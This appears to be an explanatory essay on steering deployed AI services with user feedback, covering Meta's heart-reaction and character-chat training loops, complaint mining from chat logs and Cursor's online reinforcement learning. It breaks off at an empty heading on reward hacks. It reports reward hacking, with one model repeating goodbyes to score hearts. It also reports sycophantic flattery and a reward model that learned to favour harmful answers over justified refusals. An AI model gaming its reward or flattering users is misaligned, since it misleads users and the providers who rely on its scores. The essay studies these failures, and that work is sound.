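# Steering deployed AI services with user feedback: signals, simulated communities, stability and gaming

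## The feedback loop between users and a deployed model, and the case for it

A company that runs an AI model as an online service can record how users react to its answers, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or by rephrasing a question and trying again. If the company trains the model on these reactions, releases the new version and records reactions to that, it has built a feedback loop. Each full pass is a round. Most providers do this to improve their product, but some researchers hope that repeated rounds of public feedback will also move a model toward the values of the people it affects.

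The feedback loop is possible because a cloud AI service runs its model on the provider's own computers, which people reach over the internet through an app, a web page or another company's software. It is an example of what Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, call software as a service, in which the customer uses the provider's application but does not control the servers behind it or, apart from a few settings, what the application can do. One update therefore changes the model for everybody. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to its users in two days in April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people.

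Every request also passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can store it along with whatever the user did next. Mell and Grance list metering as an essential feature of cloud computing, but they mean metering things like storage, bandwidth and active accounts. Keeping the text of conversations is a separate decision, and there is a lot of text to keep. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out that answering queries now takes more computing power than training does. By contrast, someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can stay on the old version for years and send nothing back.

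### One round, step by step

A company might offer schools a homework helper that explains problems students type in. Each round of the helper's feedback loop has six steps.

1. Serve. The company puts version 1 online, and students ask it questions.
2. Record. The company logs each question and answer with the student's reaction. A thumbs-up, a rating or a written complaint is explicit feedback, which the student gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company reads as a reaction, such as asking the same thing again in other words.
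3. Select. Staff remove names and unsafe material, throw out near-duplicates and draw a sample small enough to train on.
4. Train. Engineers adjust the model so that answers like the well-received ones become more likely.
5. Test. They compare the candidate with version 1, first on stored questions and then on a small share of live students.
6. Release. If the candidate passes, it becomes version 2 for everyone, and students start reacting to its answers.

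Each release shapes the next round's data. If version 2 writes out full solutions where version 1 gave hints, the logs will soon hold thousands of reactions to full solutions and hardly any to hints. The company therefore learns about its current model but very little about the alternatives.

Meta has run a cycle of this kind on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of them came out after the public launch in July 2024. In the selection step, no single character could supply more than 3% of the sampled conversations, however popular it was, and at least 10% of the samples had to be opening turns. These rules seem sensible, but they show how far staff decide whose reactions count, and for how much, before any training starts.

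### The tools for training and testing

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a finished model. Engineers collect examples of good answers and continue training until the model assigns a higher probability to each word of those answers. For the homework helper, teachers might write the examples.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require an example answer for the model to copy. The model writes several responses to a question, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people will judge a response. A reward model that predicts one particular user reaction is called a user-signal model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million logged examples at Meta to build one that estimates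 the chance that a response will get a heart emoji. Providers rarely rely on one score. OpenAI combines several, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one shapes the resulting model.

A model that chases any score hard enough tends to drift into odd behaviour, such as repeating itself or switching languages. The usual brake is the KL penalty, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in essence as follows:

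training score = reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen earlier version, and λ sets how much drift costs. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the homework helper's answers can vary only in whether they praise the student. If the reference model gives praise in 50% of answers and the new model in 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If praise goes from 1% to 50%, it is 1.61. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but the penalty for the second is more than four times as large because the reference model almost never gave praise and the new model often does.

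In a repeated loop, the choice of reference model matters a lot. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the model as it was after fine-tuning, but can also be a later checkpoint. If a provider always uses its latest release as the reference, the penalty applies only to the newest step, so ten small steps in the same direction could change the model a lot without one large penalty.

The A/B test comes last. The provider randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares what they do, so that a difference in behaviour reflects the model rather than the kind of person using it. Han and colleagues compared three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests, in which seven of the eight public releases beat the baseline on engagement, Meta's measure of how widely and how deeply people used the product. The best release increased depth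 by 19.4%. This is good evidence that a loop can raise a metric its provider has chosen, but not that the metric measures anything worthwhile. A seven-day test would also miss slower harms, such as a homework helper leaving students worse at algebra by the end of term.

### Annotators, memory and consultation

Three other practices resemble the feedback loop, and it is easy to credit it with their strengths.

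The closest method to a user feedback loop is training on paid annotators' judgments. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, to write example answers and rank the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3. The contractors judged answers to other people's questions without seeing where those answers would end up, whereas in a feedback loop the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Real systems often mix the two. Nie and colleagues at Meta used annotators' preferences as the main reward and user signals as a secondary one, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The gains in their A/B tests therefore did not come from user feedback alone.

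With personal memory, a service can store one student's preference for short answers and give it to the model each time that student logs in. The model does not change, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that an improvement that depends on feedback in the conversation disappears when the feedback is removed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine personalization with training. They train a shared model on user conversations, each paired with a short written "persona" of the user, so that it learns to answer different people differently.

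Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes an alternative, public consultation, in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). To decide how to handle a surge of AI-generated scam advertisements, the government sent 200,000 text messages at random, and a representative group of 447 citizens deliberated in groups of ten. New laws followed within months. The participants knew what they were deciding and had to listen to each other, whereas users in a feedback loop react alone, to one answer at a time, and many won't know that their clicks influence the model. The loop's advantage is that it keeps running after a citizens' panel would have ended.

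### Three meanings of "social values"

In claims that a loop serves social values, "social values" can mean at least three things. The term may refer to a measure the provider has chosen, such as equal accuracy for different groups of users. It may refer to total approval, which is what users as a whole like best. Or it may refer to reflective endorsement, which is what a community would support after learning the facts and discussing them.

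Total approval, equal accuracy and reflective endorsement can favour different models. Suppose the homework helper has 1,000 students, 900 writing in English and 100 in Spanish, and the company has three candidate models (the numbers are invented). Candidate A writes out full solutions. It is right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish, and it pleases 80% of the English speakers and half of the Spanish speakers, or 770 students. Candidate B has had extra training in Spanish, which made it somewhat less accurate in English. It is right 90% of the time in both languages and pleases 75% of each group, or 750 students. Candidate C gives hints and makes students do the work. Only 600 like it, but its users do better in exams, and students, parents and teachers who had seen the exam results would pick it. Total approval favours A, so a loop that runs on thumbs-up clicks will select it.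 Equal accuracy favours B, and reflective endorsement favours C.

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of more than 400 papers, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish revealed preferences, which show in what people do, from informed preferences, which people would have if they were rational and knew the facts. They object to relying on revealed preferences because people sometimes prefer things that harm them. Informed preferences are also problematic, because researchers can't just read them from the data and must correct what they observe. For example, a log of clicks doesn't record candidate C's victory, so researchers have to find that out elsewhere.

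### Society in the loop

The best-known early statement of the larger ambition is Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). It starts from the older idea of a human in the loop, an operator who supervises an automated system and steps in when it errs, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, as everyone on a plane agrees that it shouldn't crash. But people may disagree about what an algorithm that drives millions of cars should do, because a rule that protects passengers may put pedestrians at greater risk. Society then has to decide how to trade off competing values, and who benefits and who is made worse off. Rahwan describes society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract.

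By that standard, most feedback loops fall short of society-in-the-loop. Rahwan counts marking an email as spam, which helps train the filter, as human-in-the-loop, and giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is similar. The social contract would need ways for people with opposed interests to state their expectations, negotiate over them and check that the system complies. Rahwan expected this process to move at the pace of public comment on laws and regulations, far slower than feedback on individual decisions, but thought better data science would speed it up. In effect, people who steer AI services with user feedback hope that enough quick, small reactions can replace this slow negotiation.

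### The argument for steering by feedback

Advocates have real complaints about the alternatives, starting with the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, whose members agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Han and colleagues argue that annotators can no longer be assumed to speak for users once a service reaches a mass public with its own goals and contexts. Jin and colleagues add that annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting, and that the supply of their labels grows with the budget rather than with use. In a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, they found that 26.5% of user messages were renewed attempts that carried some feedback on the previous answer. On their measure of how varied the requests were, the conversations scored 0.865, only slightly above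 the better of two standard annotated datasets, which scored 0.751 and 0.848.

Experts also have blind spots, and users can discover uses for a product before its makers notice them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Tang's complaint in AI Frontiers is more about power than knowledge, because a small circle of researchers and executives defines good behaviour for billions of people who have almost no say. Rahwan grants that the public cannot master every policy question, but argues that experts can only inform a society's values, not dictate them.

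Users' values also change, and an old dataset does not reflect those changes, which is a strong reason to keep collecting feedback. However, Shen and colleagues stress that preferences may shift because people use AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates this effect by letting both neighbours and the user's own AI assistant influence each user's values. If real assistants have that effect, a provider that adapts its model to users' changing values is partly responding to changes the model caused.

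This shows that annotators and experts fall short, but not that user feedback does better. That conclusion requires five premises.

1. Signals show what serves users. A click, a complaint or a continued chat has to track whether the answer did the person any good, and not just whether it pleased at the time.
2. A simulated community can stand in for a real one. Providers cannot try every candidate on the public, so some methods, among them the one in *User-Centric Democratization towards Social Value Aligned Medical AI Services* (2023), imitate the behaviour of a community. The imitation has to react as real people would.
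3. Combined feedback expresses the community's values. Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once, so some rule must turn many reactions into one update, and the result has to deserve the name of the community's view. People who never click, or never use the service, belong to the community too.
4. Repeated rounds settle at a better model. The loop has to approach a stable point, meaning a model that retraining on the feedback it provokes leaves unchanged, and that point has to be an improvement on the start.
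5. Gaming does not pay. The model must not be able to raise its score by a route that brings users no benefit, which is reward hacking. Users must not gain from strategic feedback, which they give to bend the model their way and not to report a true reaction.

A provider that learns only from live users doesn't need the second premise. How much the argument depends on the other premises varies with the meaning of "social values". If a company wants equal accuracy in English and Spanish, it can measure the gap directly and correct it, regardless of what users click. If it wants total approval, it must also consider whose clicks are missing. The argument depends most on the first and third premises when the goal is reflective endorsement, because no step in a round gives anyone an occasion to reflect.

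## What user signals measure

The argument for steering by feedback assumes that users' reactions show what benefits them. Chat logs partly support this assumption. Users complain often and in many cases say what was wrong with the answer. They express approval much less often, and it tends to depend more on an answer's tone than on its accuracy. Neither reaction reflects consequences that users don't notice, or notice only weeks later.

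### Common signals and clear signals

The signals a provider can collect differ in how common they are, how easy they are to interpret and how soon they arrive. Emoji reactions are fairly easy to interpret but very rare. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages get a heart. Continued use is common but hard to interpret. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. In a sample the researchers read, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Such requests are hard to interpret because a student who moves on to the next problem, for example, may have understood the last one or given up on it.

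*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examines what people write when they do react. The researchers read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out different models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 they asked for something the answer should have included. In another 31 they told the model it was wrong, and 18 of those included a correction. Only nine were praise, and the researchers suggest this is because thanking a model is less practical than correcting it, which may get you a better answer.

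| Signal | How common | How clear | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Very rare | Shows approval, but not of what | Within seconds |
| Written praise | Rare | Shows approval, sometimes with a reason | Next message |
| Written complaint or correction | Common | Often names the fault | Next message |
| Rephrased request | Common | Suggests a failure, but the user may have changed their mind | Next message |
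| Continued chat | Very common | Could mean almost anything | Within minutes |
| Return next week | Available for every user | Can't be traced to one answer | A week or more |

Complaints also become more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn in WildChat conversations, users were trying again and giving some feedback in 83% of their messages. People who got what they wanted had presumably left by then, so long conversations overrepresent failures.

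Some signals require no deliberate reaction. A coding tool such as Cursor can record whether a programmer accepts its suggestion. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read a model's answers. This data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. That is a useful gain, but I doubt many users would let a homework helper track their gaze through a webcam.

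### Training a model on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on one signal, the heart reaction. They wanted a reaction that was unambiguous, linked to long-term satisfaction, and plentiful enough to train on. Hearts were plentiful enough because even 0.1% of Meta's traffic is a lot of messages.

Their user-signal model is a classifier trained on a million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the model's response, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. On raw traffic, a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody would leave a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. The examples labeled 0 include answers that users hated, answers they liked but didn't react to, and answers to people who didn't know the heart existed.

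Hearts are also hard to interpret. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same question, but a heart belongs to a single answer, and the user may have liked the topic or an earlier reply instead. Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison matters by randomly removing one answer from each pair in an annotated dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate. This suggests that losing the comparison does little harm by itself, but the experiment kept answers at random, whereas real users choose which messages to react to.

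The classifier predicted hearts well. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers then used it to score ten past versions of the chat model on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta can tell before a release whether a new version is likely to get more hearts. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the classifier's scores, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has been.

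Han and colleagues combined three scores for training. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and both scores came from reward models trained on annotators' judgments. The third score, predicted hearts, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions to compare.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
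| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The size of the 9.7% gain is rather uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. A reward model's score has no natural zero, so the percentage losses in helpfulness are better evidence that helpfulness fell, and fell further with more weight on hearts, than of how much worse the answers became.

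### Farewells and refusals

The rise in goodbyes is a clear example of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they wrap up a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot is likely to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and the classifier correctly learned this pattern. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the chat model for messages the classifier scored highly, and saying goodbye is a much easier way to earn a high score than holding a good conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

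Farewells probably explain very little of the extra approval, though. The most heavily trained version used "bye" in about two more messages per hundred than the baseline did. If each of those messages had twice the usual chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. The rest seems to have come mainly from tone. Han and colleagues found that the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The goodbyes were easy to catch by searching for "bye", but it is much harder to tell whether a general increase in cheerfulness is an improvement or a subtler version of the same hack.

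Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense. They didn't test this, and it would not solve another problem they found. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct, but the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that the classifier was likely to be useful only for improving tone and style.

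The classifier gave valid refusals low scores because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request, even when it was right to refuse. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they kept them and relied on the separate safety score to offset the low scores.

Complaints about justified refusals can also teach a reward model to favour harmful answers. Peng and colleagues built a dataset of 186,000 responses from WildChat, each labelled with the user's apparent satisfaction, and trained reward models on it. They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%. On harmless requests, it preferred a helpful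 answer to a refusal 97% of the time, up from 72%. It had learned to favour answering almost everything. A provider that checked only the overall quality of its labels would have missed the few hundred that caused this.

### From hearts to return visits

Han and colleagues think that hearts reflect something deeper mainly because hearts are linked with retention, which they define as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using Meta AI. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. A similar rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If half of users normally come back, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do.

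This is a correlation, and an obvious alternative explanation is that people excited about chatbots give more hearts and also come back more often, even if neither the hearts nor the answers affect whether they return. The analysis adjusted for factors such as the number of prompts people sent on their first day, but these only partly capture enthusiasm. Ten percentage points is also an enormous change for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. The most heavily trained version raised the rate by 0.028 points. Even if better-liked answers did cause people to return, and the relationship held at that scale, the odds of retention would rise by only about 0.02%.

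I'd be wary of the signal even if the link were strong and causal, because users who come back aren't necessarily better off. A student who has understood quadratic equations needs the homework helper less, while one who can't start an exercise without it will be back every evening. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals they would like to train on in future, but they warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Whether a student returns a week later depends on dozens of answers and on whether they have homework.

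### Finding complaints in chat logs

Written complaints avoid some of these difficulties because users often explain what went wrong. But a provider first has to find the complaints among millions of conversations, which are too many for a person to read.

Researchers generally use a language model to find the feedback, with mixed success. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran theirs on the conversations they had labelled by hand, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43%), and it found 58% of the real feedback. They judged many of the mistakes debatable, and used the method to extract 173,859 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations, including turns with no feedback, which is a harder test. With their improved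 instructions, the model reached a precision of 61% but found only 36% of the feedback.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude or a request for revision, and found them in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The experts agreed with each other about as much, so even careful readers often disagree on whether a user is unhappy.

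Praise in chat logs can be misleading, and its meaning can depend on where a provider collects it. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users thanking the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised answers came from attempts to "jailbreak" a model, meaning to talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. WildChat looked better in one respect, since the prompts that drew praise were on average the clearest and most demanding. Its users mostly came with real tasks, while many LMSYS users had come to test models.

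### Does training on complaints help?

Early results suggest that training on answers users have praised improves a model only slightly more than training on random chats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 praised answers, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals were raw text predictors that had not been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have improved them. To check this, the researchers trained their largest model on randomly chosen chats instead. With GPT-4 as judge, that model beat the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on praised answers. With two other judges, the difference was four and six points. Adding complaints to the training data added another one to three points.

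Shi and colleagues' gains shrink in a similar way. They took answers that had annoyed users, asked GPT-4 to write better ones that addressed each user's complaint, and trained models to prefer the new answers. Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from a 24.3% win rate to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of open-ended questions. But it reached 32.5% when trained on GPT-4's answers to prompts from an existing dataset, with no user feedback, so most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better when trained without user feedback. The benefit of user feedback was clearer on a test built from real users' complaints, where Llama 3 trained with the feedback beat the version trained without it 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%.

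Liu and colleagues separated the two effects more directly. They took prompts whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from scratch or with the complaint in view, then trained smaller models on each set. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised the Mistral model's score from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered it from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions. One possible reason is that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it is precise.

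In September 2026 the group behind the first of these studies replied with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which argues that the feedback works and the judges are at fault. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without a complaint about the error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the small Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. On real conversations, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. For cases where only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only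 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers and 54% when Qwen had.

The experiment with planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results on real conversations are weaker, because an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user's complaint asked for, and only one of the two versions had been written with the complaint in view. The automatic check for fixes also agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Biased judging might explain Liu and colleagues' bad result on WildBench, since a language model graded it and judges do worse on problems they can't solve themselves. But for now this is a conjecture, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers rather than training a model.

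The study also found that many genuine complaints shouldn't change a shared model. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but the next person may want bacon. The study classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest would be better stored as personal memory.

Choosing the right conversations seems to matter more than having many. *WildFeedback*'s filter keeps roughly 3% of WildChat. When *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained Qwen3-8B on conversations that passed this filter, its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the same number of randomly drawn conversations raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered the maths and coding score to 13.4.

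The most encouraging result comes from Peng and colleagues, whose reward models learned from complaints and signs of engagement as well as praise. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one written in a more attractive style, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. This is nearly the reverse of what Han and colleagues found with hearts, although the two teams used different data and tests. The difference may arise because people often complain when a wrong answer annoys them but send a heart when a wrong answer charms them.

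### Harm that leaves no complaint

Even a vague complaint is useful. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Qwen3-8B only that its answer contained a mistake, it fixed 59.5% of a sample of planted errors, compared with 49.2% when they told it nothing. Naming the problem raised this to about 66%, and explaining the solution to 81%. The complaints in this experiment were always true, and real ones sometimes aren't, but more specific complaints probably still help more.

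A lack of complaints doesn't show that an answer was correct. A student who receives a wrong but convincing explanation has no reason to complain, and may well leave a heart. The student might discover the mistake in an exam three weeks later, if at all, and is unlikely to return to the old chat to change the rating.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found evidence of this gap between approval and benefit in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or leading them to judgments or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk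 received a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and the study assessed the risk of harm, not whether harm occurred. Still, the ratings would not reveal these risks, and a loop trained on them might learn to produce more such conversations.

In a few cases the harm was visible. Some users sent personal messages that they had asked Claude to write, then later told it they regretted sending them, with remarks like "it wasn't me". The researchers could see this only because these users returned to the chat and said so. If a user regrets a message but closes the app without saying so, the log looks the same as a satisfied user's.

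## How feedback becomes an update, and how often

Designs for turning user feedback into model updates differ most in their responsiveness, the time it takes for a user's reaction to change the model. Meta's character chat model takes weeks and Cursor's coding models take hours, while some research systems from 2026 learn from a conversation as soon as it ends. A faster loop trains on reactions to the current model, but gives the provider less time to find out what one update did before making the next.

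### Rounds that take weeks

The feedback loop that Nie and colleagues built at Meta is slow. After the public launch, releases came 19 to 41 days apart, and users' reactions went through several filters in between.

The annotators who supply the main reward read a sample of conversations, including some from real users, and choose the more engaging of two responses. The team drops pairs in which one response is much longer or has many more emojis, so that the reward model can't use length or emojis as a shortcut. The reward model then learns to give each response a score r, such that

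chance that annotators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores two points higher, it predicts 88%.

Users' reactions have a smaller role. To build training examples, the team has a model write several responses to a real user's message and keeps the best one if it scores high enough. Two user-signal models, which predict a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, help rank the responses. The chat model learns to imitate the responses that were kept. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the annotators' reward model scores the responses.

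Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of reinforcement learning because of four biases they found. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, which is the farewell problem Han and colleagues had with hearts. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a user-signal model can predict reactions from the activity rather than the quality of the response. Finally, the user-signal models gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

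The problem with annotators' judgments is that they go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the response that annotators preferred in 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but in only 57.2% of October's. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model themselves, the reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Adding October's data raised its accuracy on the two sets of October comparisons to 72.1% and 64.4%. A provider that keeps updating its chat model therefore has to keep updating the reward model too. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) automates this by retraining the reward model every few hundred steps on fresh judgments of the latest version's responses, though these judgments come from an expert model and not a person.

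### Meta's results and the failure of version 12

In Meta's seven-day A/B tests, typically 10% of traffic went to the new version and 10% to the current one. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth is how much active users did. Of the seven releases that beat the baseline, five raised depth by a statistically significant margin. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The researchers count all seven as gains on both measures, but breadth fell by 0.38% for version 8, well within the margin of error.

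Version 12, released in November 2024, was the one that failed. The team measures each version's win rate, which is how often its reward models score the new version's responses above the previous version's. On user traffic, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7%, the highest of any release. On internal traffic, which comes from testers such as contractors and content specialists, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth dropped by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably because it had been trained on too few similar examples.

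The team then set a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. The ceiling is only a rough guide. Before it was set, Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%. Version 14 later exceeded it, at 68.1%, and still raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The gap looks like the better warning, because no other release after the launch had an internal win rate below 49%. But this conclusion rests on a single failure, and the next one may look different.

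Meta optimized for engagement throughout, not for social values. A user who lost a night's sleep chatting would raise the depth score. The model also improved in other ways, and the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But most of that drop came before the public launch, and Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who marked violations and rewrote bad responses.

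### Rounds that take hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs a much faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company turns these decisions into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

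expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore beats staying silent only when p is above 25%. More generally, if an acceptance gets a reward of a and a rejection gets a penalty of b, the threshold is b / (a + b). Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise it to 40%. By setting these numbers, Cursor, rather than the programmers who use it, decides how much an unwanted interruption matters compared with a useful suggestion. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of things like the size of the suggestion.

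The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, of which they would accept about 30 and reject about 49.

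Cursor releases new versions so often because of the mathematics of its training method, which is called policy gradient. The method estimates how to change the model's weights with this formula:

∇J(θ) = average of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the code on the screen, a for the suggestion, R for the reward it earned and π(a | s) for the probability that the model would make it. The term with π gives the change in weights that would make the suggestion more likely. Multiplying by the reward strengthens that change for accepted suggestions and reverses it for rejected ones. The average is only correct if the suggestions came from the model being updated. Each update changes the model, so Cursor has to put the new version in front of users and collect new reactions, which Jain reports takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At more than 400 million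 requests a day, each update can draw on at least 25 million requests.

GitHub's rival product incorporates user feedback more slowly. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades the suggestions during training, and users' reactions come in only when GitHub runs A/B tests. The newest model and the software around it reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Some of what users dislike about an AI service is easier to fix outside the model. In another test, GitHub left the model unchanged but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, and dismissals fell by 22%.

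### Cursor's agent and its two reward hacks

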